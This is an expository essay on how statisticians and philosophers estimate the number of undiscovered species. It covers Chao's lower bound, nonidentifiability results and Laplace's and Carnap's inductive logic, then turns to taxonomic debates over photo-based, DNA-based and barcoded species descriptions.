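Suppose a forest contains a billion insects. Five hundred common species make up 99.9 per cent of them, and the remaining million insects belong to 10,000 rare species with 100 members each. An ecologist draws 3,000 insects at random. On average, three of them will belong to rare species, and about one time in twenty none will. The sample will almost certainly give the combined share of the rare species to within a fraction of a percentage point, but it will contain only about 500 of the forest's 10,500 species.

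Virtually every sample of 3,000 from this forest misses about 95 per cent of the species. Williams's argument therefore can't show that a sample contains most of the kinds in its population. The argument requires nearly all large samples to be representative whatever the population is like. This requirement fails for the number of kinds, because that number isn't a proportion of the individuals. The view that statistics supports only a minimum number of species rests on a theorem that makes this limit exact.

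The argument does work for the missing mass, since that is a share of individuals. The Good-Turing estimate for the Costa Rican wasps is 403 singletons divided by 21,669 specimens, or 1.86 per cent. If the specimens were independent draws, a bound that Herbert Robbins proved implies that at least 86 per cent of samples this large, from any population, give an estimate within 1.86 percentage points of the truth. By Williams's reasoning, the missing mass is therefore probably above zero, which would mean that some wasp species remain uncaught. This supports claim (a) but gives no number for claim (c), and it is open to the same objection about what "probably" means.

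### "Nothing new exists" as a universal claim

To deny claim (a) is to say that every living thing belongs to a species already found. Philosophers have long studied how observations support universal claims of this kind, using systems of inductive logic that assign probabilities to hypotheses on given evidence. The oldest result is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived from the assumption that every possible share is equally likely beforehand. If an event has happened n times in N trials, the rule gives the probability that it will happen next time as

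(n + 1)/(N + 2).

After 90 white balls in 100 draws, for example, the chance of another white ball is 91/102, or 89 per cent. If all n observations so far have fit a pattern, the chance that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2).

Now suppose a wood contains N = 1,000,000 insects, and the first n = 1,000 that an ecologist examines all belong to species on an existing list. By Laplace's rule, the chance that the next insect is also on the list is 1,001/1,002, or 99.9 per cent. The chance that the next two are both on it is 1,001/1,002 × 1,002/1,003. The 1,002s cancel, leaving 1,001/1,003. The same cancellation continues all the way to the last insect in the wood, so the chance that all N conform is

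(n + 1)/(N + 1) = 1,001/1,000,001, or about 0.1 per cent.

The ecologist should therefore be 99.9 per cent sure that the next insect belongs to a listed species, and also 99.9 per cent sure that the wood contains at least one unlisted species. They would have to examine half the insects in the wood to be even 50 per cent sure that the list was complete.

The result depends heavily on the prior probabilities. Zabell explains that Thomas Bayes reached the same starting point by assuming that every possible number of successes is equally likely. The wood could contain anywhere from 0 to 1,000,000 unlisted insects, so under that assumption each number starts with a probability of one in 1,000,001. Finding no unlisted insects in the whole wood is initially as improbable as finding exactly 317,204. Observing 1,000 listed insects multiplies the probability that there are no unlisted ones by 1,001,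 but this only raises it to about one in a thousand.

Rudolf Carnap, who developed inductive logic in the mid-twentieth century, faced a more extreme version of this result. As N grows without limit, (n + 1)/(N + 1) falls to zero for any fixed n. In an infinite universe, then, no finite number of observations could give a universal law any probability above zero. Carnap later generalised Laplace's rule to cover t possible kinds. If kind i has appeared nᵢ times in n observations, the chance that it appears next is

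(nᵢ + k)/(n + kt),

where k is a positive number that controls how slowly the system learns. Changing k doesn't help. After a run without exceptions, the chance of one at the next observation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, and the sum of such a series has no limit, so an exception is certain to turn up eventually.

Carnap accepted this. He argued that an engineer building a bridge needs the laws of physics to hold for that bridge, not throughout the universe, and that the probability of one more conforming case can be very high. That reply doesn't help with undiscovered species, where the question is whether an exception exists anywhere.

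The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka changed the prior probabilities instead. He gave a probability above zero to every statement of the form "exactly these kinds exist". If observers keep finding the same few kinds, the probability that only those kinds exist rises towards 1, even in an infinite universe. Zabell describes a later version, by Hintikka and Ilkka Niiniluoto, in which the chance of seeing a given kind next also depends on how many possible kinds remain unseen.

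The effect of such a change is easy to calculate for the wood. In each row of this table, the ecologist has examined the same 1,000 insects and found them all on the list:

| Assumption before sampling | Chance that all 1,000,000 insects are on the list |
|---|---|
| Every number of unlisted insects is equally likely | 0.1% |
| 50% chance of none; otherwise every number from 1 up is equally likely | 99.9% |
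| 50% chance of none; otherwise exactly one | 50.0% |

The near certainty of exceptions in the first row is an artefact of the assumptions, since a reasonable change in them reverses it. The second row is no more trustworthy, because its result depends on assuming that unlisted insects, if there are any, are probably common, in which case 1,000 draws would have found some. The third row is the most useful. If there is only one unlisted insect, a sample of 1,000 has a 99.9 per cent chance of missing it, so a sample with no unlisted insects is almost no evidence that the list is complete.

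More observations of known kinds can even count against a universal claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology* (2015) describes an example from I. J. Good in which the world contains either 100 ravens, all black, or 1,000 ravens, of which one is not black. In both cases there are also a million other things. Someone picks an object at random, and it is a black raven. That is about ten times as likely in the second world, so the black raven is evidence that not all ravens are black.

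Corbet had better evidence than the ecologist in the wood, because his sample included 118 species he had caught only once, whereas the ecologist had a long run of familiar species. Those 118 species support the case for unseen butterflies without Laplace's assumption that "no exceptions" was extremely improbable to begin with.

### Kinds that nobody foresaw

Carnap's formula requires a list of possible kinds in advance, which a collector in an unexplored forest doesn't have. One remedy is to include a catch-all, such as "something I haven't thought of". Some philosophers object that nobody can justify giving a probability to a statement so obscure. In *Beliefs About the Unobserved*, de Canson (2020) argues that people who may have overlooked something should include a catch-all, and that its probability is no harder to justify than any other. This is of limited help, because de Canson also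 defends an approach to rationality on which no coherent degree of confidence about the unobserved is better justified than any other.

The English mathematician Augustus De Morgan had proposed a number for the catch-all in 1838. Suppose a collector knows of t species before starting and then makes N observations. De Morgan's rule gives the chance that the next observation is of a new species as

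1/(N + t + 1).

Zabell shows that the rule is consistent by describing an urn that produces these probabilities. At the start, the urn holds t balls of different colours and one black ball. After drawing a coloured ball, the collector puts it back with another of the same colour. After drawing the black ball, the collector puts it back with a ball of an entirely new colour. There is always exactly one black ball, and after N draws there are N + t + 1 balls altogether. If the black ball has a weight of θ instead of 1, the chance of something new becomes

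θ/(N + t + θ).

De Morgan gave no clear justification for the rule, but Zabell draws one from the work of the mathematician John Kingman. A collector who can't name the species in advance can still have opinions about patterns, such as how common the most abundant species will be. Zabell assumes that records with the same pattern of counts are equally probable, whatever the species are and whatever order they appear in. Kingman starts with a fixed list of kinds and a standard prior that treats them all alike. As the list grows without limit, some kind can still be common even though the chance that any named kind is common approaches zero. The resulting probabilities follow De Morgan's rule with t = 0.

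De Morgan's own value of θ = 1 fits the butterfly data very badly. Starting from no known species, it predicts about 10 species among 9,031 specimens, with one singleton on average, but Corbet caught 620 species, 118 of them singletons. With θ fixed, the prediction also doesn't depend on how varied the sample is. After ten beetles, the rule with θ = 1 and t = 0 gives a chance of 1/11 that the next belongs to a new species, whether the ten were all of one species or all of different ones.

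The remedy is to estimate θ from the sample. The ten meadow beetles included five species, and the rule predicts five on average when θ is about 3.3. The estimated chance that the next beetle belongs to a new species is then 3.3/13.3, or 25 per cent, compared with a Good-Turing estimate of 30 per cent and a true value of 20 per cent. In a large sample, θ is close to the expected number of singletons, so the two methods give similar answers. For the Malayan butterflies, Fisher's curve corresponds to a θ of about 135 and a chance of a new species of about 1.5 per cent, close to the Good-Turing figure of 1.3 per cent.

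The rule assumes an endless supply of species before anyone has looked, so even with a well-chosen θ it is not independent evidence that undiscovered species exist. Under the rule, the chance of finding a new species never reaches zero, and it falls so slowly that new species would keep appearing forever if sampling never stopped. Zabell's assumption about patterns doesn't require an endless supply, since a forest with exactly 500 species also satisfies it.

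## The case that statistics can support only a minimum number

I. J. Good doubted that anyone could usually estimate the number of species. Mao and Lindsay (2007), in *Estimating the Number of Classes*, quote his view that statisticians can find "only an appropriate lower bound to that number", because there may well be "a very large number of extremely rare species".

On a second trip, Corbet could expect to catch about 118 butterflies from species he had missed on the first. Dividing 118 by the average number he would catch of each missed species gives the number of missed species. His counts rule out a very high average, which sets a minimum on the number of missed species, but they don't rule out a very low one, so they set no maximum.

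### Why Corbet probably missed at least 94 species

On average, a species Corbet missed should be no easier to catch than one he caught once, and we can estimate how easy those are to catch from the species he caught twice. Suppose he set aside each of his 9,031 butterflies in turn. Exactly one other member of its species would remain whenever the butterfly belonged to a species he had caught twice. There were 74 such species, which makes 148 butterflies. On a second trip of the same size, he should therefore catch about 148 butterflies from the 118 species he had caught once, or an average of 1.25 per species.

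If the missed species also averaged 1.25, it would take 94 of them to supply the expected 118 butterflies. If they averaged less, it would take more. With n₁ for the number of singletons and n₂ for the number of doubletons, the rule is

missed species ≥ n₁² / (2n₂).

For Corbet this gives 118²/148 = 94, and adding the 620 species he caught makes at least 714.

The statistician Anne Chao published this inequality in 1984. In *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, Chao and Colwell (2017) recall that it was at first of mathematical and statistical interest, and that researchers in other fields rarely applied it for a decade. Her proof uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which holds for any two lists of numbers a and b: (Σab)² ≤ (Σa²) × (Σb²). The proof doesn't require the assumption that missed species are harder to catch.

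1. Let λ again be the expected catch of a species. For each species, caught or missed, set a = e^(−λ/2) and b = λe^(−λ/2).
2. The inequality becomes (Σλe^(−λ))² ≤ (Σe^(−λ)) × (Σλ²e^(−λ)).
3. By the Poisson formula, Σλe^(−λ) is the expected number of singletons, Σe^(−λ) is the expected number of missed species, and Σλ²e^(−λ) is twice the expected number of doubletons.
4. Dividing both sides by twice the expected number of doubletons gives the rule.

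The proof works no matter how unequal the species' abundances are. Chao and Colwell also give a version that counts species found in exactly one trap and in exactly two. This version assumes that the traps are independent of one another, but not that the individual animals are, so butterflies that fly together distort the estimate less.

The inequality holds for expected counts, but real counts vary by chance. For Corbet's data, *Nonparametric species richness estimation under convexity constraint* (Durot, Huet and colleagues, 2014) reports a 95 per cent interval of 679 to 770 around the bound of 714. The upper figure is the highest plausible value of the minimum, so the actual number of butterfly species could be greater than 770.

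The bound is exact if every species is equally easy to catch, which almost never happens. Chao and Colwell show that it is also nearly exact if the missed species and the singletons are equally easy to catch on average, however much the common species vary. Otherwise the bound can be only half the true number, as in an example from Daley and Smith's *Better lower bounds for missing species* (2016). For a sample with 1,000 singletons and 500 doubletons, Chao's bound is 1,000 missed species. That sample could come from 2,718 equally catchable species, of which the collector missed 1,000, or from 4,000 species of very unequal catchability, of which the collector missed 2,000.

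Statisticians can raise the bound by using more of the table. Mao and Lindsay give a series of bounds, and the next one also uses the species caught three and four times. It raises the minimum number of missed species from 1,000 to 1,333 in the population of 4,000, and from 94 to 131 in Corbet's data, for a minimum total of 751 species. Each further bound is closer to the truth but more sensitive to chance.

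Misidentified singletons inflate the minimum too. If 20 of Corbet's 118 singletons were mistakes, the minimum number of missed species would fall from 94 to 65. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, note that researchers often delete singletons from DNA surveys before analysis because they are likely sequencing errors. Chao's formula would then give a minimum of zero missed species, however many were actually missed.

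### A million species that leave no trace

Suppose Malaya had a million more butterfly species, each so rare or elusive that Corbet could expect to catch only one ten-millionth of a specimen per trip. His expected catch from all million together would be 0.1 butterflies per trip. The chance of catching none of them would be e^(−0.1), or about 90 per cent, and in that case his table would be exactly the same as if the extra species did not exist.

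Chao's lower bound of 714 is correct in either case. An upper limit would have to exceed a million to be correct in both, and even that would not be enough, because a billion species with an expected catch of one ten-billionth each would also leave the table unchanged 90 per cent of the time.

Mao and Lindsay expressed this difficulty as a theorem about the odds that a collector misses a species, meaning the expected number of species missed for each one found. A 95 per cent upper limit is honest if it is correct at least 95 per cent of the time, whatever the population is like. They proved that any such limit on these odds must be infinite at least 95 per cent of the time. If a method always gives a finite interval, there are populations for which that interval almost never contains the true odds.

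Let Q be the distribution of λ among the species found, and let θ be the odds that a species was missed. For every species found with expected catch λ, the collector missed an average of 1/(e^λ − 1) similar species, so θ is the average of 1/(e^λ − 1) over Q. A collector who finds n species should estimate the total as n(1 + θ). When λ is close to zero, 1/(e^λ − 1) is about 1/λ, which grows without limit as λ approaches zero.

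Now change Q slightly. Keep a share 1 − s of it as it was, and give the remaining share s to species with an expected catch of only s². This has two effects:

- The probability of any result for a single found species changes by at most s.
- The odds θ rise by about s × 1/s², which is 1/s.

If s is one in a million, the change would alter Corbet's counts for his 620 species less than 0.1 per cent of the time, yet it would add about a million missed species for each one found. Mathematicians call θ discontinuous because tiny changes in the distribution of the data can go with unlimited changes in θ. We could work out θ if we knew that distribution exactly, but a finite sample can only approximate the distribution.

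A tiny change in the distribution can make θ much larger but not much smaller, because there must be enough hard-to-catch species to account for the singletons. Valid lower limits therefore exist, and Mao and Lindsay show how to calculate one. They apply their method to a study that identified 1,825 active genes from 2,586 fragments of genetic sequence. Their very cautious lower limit is 1.4 missed genes for every gene found.

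The theorem is slightly weaker for the number of species itself, because the number found gives a little extra information. If Malaya had 714 species and a trip typically found 620, a valid 95 per cent upper limit on the total would have to be infinite at least half the time. If a trip typically found half the species, the limit would have to be infinite at least 78 per cent of the time. When a survey finds nearly every species, the theorem no longer requires the limit to be infinite.

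Corbet's sample does set an upper limit on how common a missed species could be. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) shows that the best general limit on the share of the most common unseen category is of the order of log(K/α)/n, where K is the number of unseen categories, α is the accepted chance of error and n is the sample size. Leaving constants aside, with α at 5 per cent the limit is about 0.08 per cent of all butterflies if Corbet missed 94 species, and 0.19 per cent if he missed a million. He could therefore be confident that he had not missed a very common butterfly, however many rare ones there were.

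### Animals that are not so hard to catch

Ruling out nearly invisible species doesn't fully solve the problem. William Link of the US Geological Survey showed this in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (2003) for studies in which researchers repeatedly catch, mark and release animals to estimate a population's size. These researchers have to estimate how many individual animals, rather than species, they never caught. Link found that reasonable models could predict essentially the same observations from populations of very different sizes.

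*Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) gives an example with six rounds of trapping, in which every animal has at least a 5 per cent chance of being caught at least once. In one population, the chance of capture in each round is spread evenly between about 1 and 76 per cent. In the other, the animals fall into three groups, with chances of 16, 45 and 69 per cent. Both populations produce exactly the same proportions of animals caught once, twice and so on up to six times. But for every 100 animals caught, another 22 are missed in the evenly spread population and 15 in the grouped one.

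Studying more animals in the same six rounds would not help, because even unlimited data of this kind could not determine the population size. Statisticians call such a quantity "not identifiable."

Link later concluded that, without strong assumptions, the counts provide essentially no information about the number missed. Mao (2008), in *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes*, calls this over-pessimistic, because the counts still determine a minimum. In one study, researchers caught 187 individuals once, 56 twice and 28 three times. Mao finds that populations with 209, 234, 263 or 297 missed individuals can all reproduce these counts exactly. Chao's formula, adjusted for three rounds of capture, gives a minimum of 208. In Link's six-round example, Mao's results imply a minimum of 15 missed animals per 100 caught.

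Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, replied that the model's parameters become identifiable if the analysis also uses the total number of animals caught. But they showed that the resulting estimates of the share of animals missed converge to the same kind of minimum.

### Assumptions that restore an upper limit

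Many statisticians still want a point estimate, and they can reasonably say that there is no need to guard against a possibility as far-fetched as a million unseen butterfly species. But to get a point estimate, they have to assume something that limits the number of species that are very hard to catch.

A statistician can assume that the expected catches of all species, found and missed, follow a particular curve, then fit that curve to the species found and calculate how many were missed. Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, answered Link by giving conditions under which a chosen family of curves determines the population size. The data can rule out a family that fits badly, but may not distinguish between two that fit well. In another of Link's examples, two standard curves predict capture frequencies that differ by no more than about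 0.1 percentage points, yet one implies 83 missed animals for every 100 caught and the other 156.

How much the choice matters depends on the data. Durot and colleagues applied several methods to Corbet's butterflies and to the gene data that Mao and Lindsay had used, which come from tomato flowers. The brackets give 95 per cent intervals where they could calculate them:

| Method | Butterfly species (620 found) | Tomato genes (1,825 found) |
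|---|---|---|
| Chao's lower bound | 714 (679 to 770) | 5,888 (5,275 to 6,610) |
| Convexity | 782 (730 to 834) | 4,439 (4,257 to 4,621) |
| Best-fitting mixture, with no curve assumed | 722 (687 to 913) | 7,417 (6,009 to over 10 million) |
| Smooth mixture of gamma curves | 744 | 13,960 |

The butterfly figures are within 10 per cent of one another, while the highest gene figure is three times the lowest. The agreement on butterflies is somewhat reassuring, but there could still be a large group of species that Corbet had almost no chance of catching. Schmitz and Rahmann compared many estimators on real and simulated data and found that the most accurate one depended on the mix of rare and common species, which researchers usually don't know in advance.

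Durot and colleagues propose a method that assumes the counts are convex, meaning that the drops between successive counts shrink, instead of choosing a particular curve. Corbet's first four counts, 118, 74, 44 and 24, drop by 44, 30 and 20. If the drops also shrink from zero catches onwards, the number of missed species must exceed 118 by at least 44, which gives another lower bound, 162. To turn this bound into an estimate, Durot and colleagues assume that the drop from zero catches to one is exactly as large as the drop from one to two. They argue that any excess at zero would represent species that could never be caught and so are absent from the area.

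But a species with an expected catch of one ten-millionth is almost impossible to distinguish from an absent one, so this assumption excludes the species in dispute. Researchers can check the shape of the table for species caught at least once, but not at zero catches. Durot and colleagues simulated populations of 5,000 species in which the rule failed only at zero and the collector missed about 35 per cent of species. The estimates were about 11 per cent too high on average, and the 95 per cent intervals lay entirely above the true number in all 1,000 simulations.

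In the gene data, the whole convexity interval, 4,257 to 4,621, lies below the interval for Chao's lower bound. If researchers sampled the fragments independently and at random, the convexity assumption is almost certainly wrong for those genes.

Bayesians use a prior probability for the number of species, or for the pattern of their abundances. They don't promise to be right for every possible population, so the theorem doesn't prevent them from giving a finite upper limit. But that limit depends largely on the prior. Someone who first gave the extra million Malayan species a 50 per cent chance of existing would still give them 47.5 per cent after seeing that Corbet had caught none.

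Rigon, Hsu and Dunson (2025), in *A Bayesian theory for estimation of biodiversity*, study a widely used family of priors with a parameter σ. The number of species in an unlimited population is finite if σ is negative, and infinite "regardless of the observed data" if σ is zero or positive. Researchers can test a choice of σ by how well it predicts further samples, but the value that predicts best may imply an infinite total. Rigon and colleagues report that models with a finite total fit some datasets poorly, and that models with an infinite total often predict better for very diverse groups.

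A model with infinitely many species can still give a finite number for a finite forest. When σ is zero, the number of species grows with the logarithm of the number of trees. Ecologists used this model to estimate that the Amazon has about 12,500 tree species, or about 15,000 in a later study. Doubling the number of trees would add only about 520 species to the later estimate, so even a large error in the tree count would change it little. An error in the assumed curve could change it a great deal.

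A prior on the number of species can mislead when data are scarce. *Bayesian analysis of product feature allocation models* (2024) describes simulations with 500 species and a prior guess of 400. The estimates got worse as the sample shrank from 5,000 to 200, although a more flexible prior still recovered the true number.

Biology also limits how rare a living species can be. If every species makes up at least 1/k of all individuals, there can be at most k species, as *Regularized Weighted Chebyshev Approximations for Support Estimation* (2019) points out. *Chebyshev polynomials, moment matching, and optimal estimation of the unseen* (2015) shows that, under this condition, a sample much larger than k/log k individuals is enough to estimate the number of species accurately, although seeing every species may take about k log k individuals. For k = 1 million, ignoring constants, those figures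 are about 72,000 and 14 million.

The strongest reply to the example of the million butterflies is that if those species were hard to catch only because they were rare, each would make up about one butterfly in 90 billion. Malaya would then need at least 90 billion butterflies for each species to have even one living member.

Assuming a realistic minimum population for each species still leaves a wide range for the number of species missed. If Malaya had a billion butterflies and no species could survive with fewer than 1,000, Corbet's missing mass of 1.3 per cent would represent 13 million butterflies, enough for at most about 13,000 missed species, compared with the minimum of 94. Biologists can test the assumed minimum population by studying small populations, but not by using Corbet's table. A minimum population also doesn't guarantee a minimum chance of being caught. A butterfly species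 with 10,000 living members that never leaves the treetops might have no chance of entering a net near the ground.

### What a minimum establishes

Claim (a), that some undiscovered species exist, needs only a lower limit above the number of species already found. For claim (b), Corbet's table supports a minimum of 679 species, the lower end of the interval around Chao's bound, which is higher than the 643 that came from forecasting a second trip. Claim (c), an estimate of the total, needs an assumption about the species that are hardest to catch, and the counts alone can't supply it.

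A minimum is sometimes high enough to show that most species or genes are undiscovered. The lower limit for tomato genes was 1.4 missed for every one found, which shows that the researchers had missed most of them. Corbet's minimum doesn't show this for butterflies. Neither does the lower bound of 2,394 species for the Costa Rican wasps, because collectors had already found 1,414, more than half of that number.

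A minimum can also be enough for a practical decision. Mao imagines a study that has identified 20,000 people in Los Angeles who inject drugs. The true number could be anything from 20,000 to the city's whole population, but health officials could plan better if they knew it was at least 30,000.

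## The case that existence claims need direct evidence

Corbet's table would probably look the same whether or not Malaya had a million extra butterfly species that were almost impossible to catch. One response is to not believe in a species until someone has caught a specimen or found something it left behind. This rule excludes the million species, but also the 94 or more that Corbet probably missed.

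The best argument for the rule is that a failed search can't refute a claim that something exists, as the philosopher Karl Popper pointed out in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). One white raven would refute the claim that all ravens are black, though nobody can prove that claim, because another raven may always turn up. The same bird would prove that white ravens exist, but failing to find one wouldn't show that they don't, because one might live somewhere nobody looked. The claim that undiscovered species exist therefore seems impossible to refute. Even if every trap comes back full of familiar insects, someone can say the new ones are elsewhere. Since failed searches can't count against such a claim, perhaps we should accept only a specimen as evidence for it.

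A defender of the rule can accept a footprint, a hair or DNA in the soil as well as a body, because all of these come from the animal itself. Corbet's 118 singletons, by contrast, are butterflies he caught, and the species he missed had no effect on his table.

People can demand direct evidence for naming a species, for estimating how many species exist, or for believing in species no one has observed. Many taxonomists want a preserved specimen before anyone names a species. The ecologist Kevin Gaston wanted estimates of the number of species to fit what specialists find in their samples. Hardly any philosopher requires direct evidence for belief, and neither Popper nor van Fraassen does.

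### What a type specimen is for

A biologist who names a species normally has to designate a type, which is usually a pressed plant, a pinned insect or a specimen in a jar. The International Association for Plant Taxonomy's *International Code of Nomenclature for algae, fungi, and plants* (2025) defines a type as the element to which a name is "permanently attached". The type doesn't have to be a typical member of its species.

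Each name needs to be tied to a specimen because biologists keep changing their minds about where one species ends and another begins. Suppose the collector in the meadow names the black beetle and pins one as the type. Years later, someone discovers that the black beetles are really two species. The species that includes the pinned beetle keeps the old name and the other gets a new one, so nobody has to guess which beetle the collector had in mind. The International Commission on Zoological Nomenclature (ICZN) likewise says in its code for animals that types settle how names apply without restricting scientists' judgement about the groups themselves.

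Types therefore exist to fix what names refer to, and a name can be invalid even when there is excellent evidence that the organism exists. In 1995 two botanists tried to name a cactus *Echinocereus sanpedroensis*. Their type was a complete plant with its roots, plus a branch, flowers and fruits from the same individual, all preserved in alcohol. The name is not valid because they had taken the parts at different times, and the botanical code requires a type to come from a single gathering.

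### A fly that escaped

In late 2014 the entomologist Stephen Marshall photographed two large black and yellow flies in a South African nature reserve. He caught one, but it escaped before he could preserve it. Marshall and Evenhuis (2015), in *New species without dead bodies*, named the species *Marleyimyia xylocopae* anyway, using a photograph to represent the type. The fly had black wings, while the two species already named in its genus had clear ones. The zoological code treats a picture of a specimen as designating the specimen shown, even if that specimen no longer exists. The code also requires an "extant" type to go into a collection, but Marshall and Evenhuis argued that an escaped fly is not extant in this sense.

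*Photography-based taxonomy is inadequate, unnecessary, and potentially harmful for biological sciences* states its conclusion in its title. Critics quoted in *A commentary on the practice of using the so-called typeless species* object that later study of an image is unlikely to reveal anything the camera missed. The photographs of the fly don't show its hind thighs, and nobody has dissected its genitalia, so a future taxonomist who needs those features to separate two similar species will not be able to check them.

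Marshall and Evenhuis agreed that preserved specimens are the best evidence, and endorsed two opponents' remark that failing to deposit a specimen one could have preserved "borders on taxonomic malpractice". They answered the complaint that people can fake photographs by replying that people can also tamper with specimens. In *New species and subspecies descriptions do not and should not always require…*, Donegan (2008) had already opposed a proposal to make preserved specimens compulsory.

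*Declaration 45*, the ICZN's 2017 compromise, permits naming a species without a preserved type specimen but discourages it. It recommends that authors explain why they have no specimen, describe their efforts to get one and provide as much other documentation as possible. Acceptable reasons for lacking one include conservation and having to destroy the specimen to identify the species.

The photographs may be too poor a basis for a name, but they are direct evidence that the flies existed.

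### Fungi known only from DNA

Soil contains DNA from many organisms that nobody has seen. Tedersoo, Bahram and colleagues (2017), in *Novel soil-inhabiting clades fill gaps in the fungal tree of life*, used such DNA to identify more than 40 previously unrecognised groups of fungi. These were not just new species but new orders and classes. (Insects are a class, and beetles are an order within it.)

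Mycologists cannot name these fungi in the usual way. Turland (2025) explains in *From the Shenzhen Code to the Madrid Code* that the type of a fungus can be a preserved specimen, an inactive culture or, with restrictions, an illustration, but not a DNA sequence. In July 2024 an international botanical congress considered two sets of proposals to change this. One would have let sequences serve as types for microscopic algae and fungi, and the other would have used sequences to fix the meaning of names that had no type. Both had already failed in a preliminary postal vote, and nobody at the congress revived them.

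Mycologists held their own congress a month later. May, Bensch and colleagues (2024), in *XII International Mycological Congress*, report that 80 per cent of the preliminary votes went against allowing DNA sequences as types. A milder proposal, which only recommended how to designate fungi known solely from DNA, needed 60 per cent to pass. A show of hands gave it 60.09 per cent, but the three people counting had reached different totals. It then got 51.76 per cent in a written ballot and failed.

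A DNA sequence therefore still can't be the type of a fungus in 2026. One committee will report in 2027 on whether a whole genome could be, and another will report in 2029 on DNA sequences more generally. Without waiting for these reports, Tedersoo, Hosseyni Moghadam and colleagues (2025) published *Thirty novel fungal lineages*, which contains formal descriptions based on environmental samples and DNA. However, the botanical code defines a specimen as material from a single species, ignoring accidental admixtures, and a soil sample contains many species. In September 2026, *Reflexicalyptrales ordo nov., a distinct Agaricomycetes lineage discovered from orchid mycorrhizae* still gave the need for physical specimens as the reason fungi known only from DNA remain unnamed.

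Turland notes that bacteria and other organisms without a cell nucleus have a separate naming code for species described from sequence data. Sequence data can therefore be enough to name a bacterium but not a fungus. This difference in the rules is no reason to think that the bacterium exists and the fungus does not.

Biologists had known one of the unnamed fungal lineages, GS25, only from environmental DNA. *Another dark taxon comes to light*, published in July 2026, reports that researchers grew a member of it from pine roots in Sweden, which showed that the DNA came from a real organism. They named the species *Semicentenialea rex*. Pine roots from Finland independently yielded the same species.

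DNA evidence can mislead too. Copying DNA before sequencing it sometimes joins fragments from different organisms, producing a sequence that belongs to neither. Blaxter (2016), in *Imagining Sisyphus happy*, calls this a significant problem. But he also describes DNA surveys that found many different kinds of microscopic flatworms in marine sediment. Biologists using microscopes had rarely seen many there, because preserved flatworms look like debris.

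### The barcoded wasps

Sharkey, Janzen and colleagues (2021) did have specimens for the species they described in *Minimalist revision and description of 403 new species in 11 subfamilies*. The specimens were Costa Rican wasps from the braconid family, which includes the microgastrines. For most of the species, the only published description of what distinguished them was a consensus barcode, a DNA sequence that combines the barcodes of all the specimens of a species.

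Meier, Blaimer and colleagues (2021), in *A re‐analysis of the data in Sharkey et al.'s (2021) minimalist revision*, objected that Sharkey's team had turned 387 of 390 barcode clusters (BINs) directly into species. Many of the species changed when Meier and colleagues sorted the same data with other algorithms. They added that outsiders could not check the BIN algorithm, because it was proprietary and used some private data. They thought later taxonomists would have to test and redescribe many of the 403 species.

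Sharkey, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *More discussion of minimalist species descriptions and clarifying some misconceptions*, replied that they had used the clusters only for a first sort, as a museum might put similar-looking insects in one tray. They had then considered the wasps' anatomy, and often the caterpillars the wasps attacked, and in several cases had found more than one species in a cluster. They were not surprised that algorithms disagreed, and pointed out that species based on anatomy also change as knowledge improves. Collecting much more evidence for each wasp would have defeated their purpose of describing species quickly. They admitted that they should have explained their method better, and that one consensus barcode was wrong because the data behind it mixed several genes.

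The reply doesn't fully answer the objection. If anatomy and diet hardly ever changed the original sorting, the barcodes may have been very accurate, or the other evidence may have had little chance to contradict them. A better test would be for specialists to sort the wasps without seeing the barcodes.

The zoological rules now clearly allow descriptions based on DNA. The ICZN's *Declaration 47*, ratified in March 2025, accepts a written-out sequence that is said to distinguish a species from its relatives. It does not accept only a statement that two species differ by, say, 3.57 per cent in one gene, because a percentage doesn't describe a feature of either species. The declaration is an interim measure, and the ICZN was still preparing the next edition of its code in 2026.

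### Whether anyone observes a species

The dispute is over whether Sharkey's wasps make up 403 species, since nobody doubts that the wasps themselves exist. A collector can observe a wasp, but has to compare it with others to conclude that it belongs to a separate species, so even the most direct count of species involves some inference. With barcodes, a computer program draws the boundaries between species.

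Ratnasingham and Hebert (2013), in *A DNA-Based Registry for All Animal Species*, introduced the BIN system. They tested it on animals that taxonomists had already sorted into named species: one dataset of bees, three of butterflies and moths, two of fish and two of birds. Colwell and colleagues cite the results in support of their own use of BINs. The last column of this table shows roughly how many clusters 1,000 named species would produce, assuming that the program merges species in pairs and splits them in two:

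| Result | Share of species | Clusters per 1,000 species |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster and species match exactly | 89.2% | 892 |
| Two or more species lumped in one cluster | 7.9% | 40 |
| One species split between clusters | 2.7% | 54 |
| Both lumped and split | 0.3% | 3 |

The clusters are wrong for about one species in ten, but lumping and splitting largely cancel out, so the total of 989 clusters is only about 1 per cent too low. BINs can therefore be good enough for counting species even if they are unreliable for identifying any particular one. Colwell and colleagues report an almost perfect correlation between the numbers of clusters and species (R² = 0.999), but this does not show that the counts are equal, because the correlation would be just as high if every dataset had half as many clusters as species.

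None of the test datasets included the tiny flies and parasitic wasps that make up many of the undescribed insect species. For wasps, Colwell and colleagues cite a study of more than 400 Costa Rican braconids in which clusters undercounted species by only 1 per cent. But this appears to be the disputed revision, whose species began as BINs, and several of its researchers also worked on the 2026 estimate. In another study, all but seven of the 84 species in one microgastrine genus matched a single cluster. A study of Swedish scuttle flies is more independent, because Meier was one of its researchers. According to Sharkey and colleagues, its clusters matched 85 per cent of the species.

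At the 2.7 per cent rate, splitting could not explain most of the 403 singletons among the Costa Rican microgastrines. About 38 of the 1,414 species would be spurious, and even if all 38 were singletons, 365 would remain. Splitting would have to be about ten times as common to explain all 403.

### Gaston's objection to 30 million insects

In 1991 Gaston directly tested the entomologist Terry Erwin's claim that there might be 30 million species of insects and related animals. Taxonomists had named roughly a million insects, so if Erwin were right, about 97 per cent of species would be undescribed. Specialists examining fresh tropical samples should therefore find that nearly every species was new. Gaston consulted specialists and concluded that the share of undescribed species they found was too small to fit Erwin's figure. He thought a total below 10 million, perhaps about 5 million, was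 more plausible.

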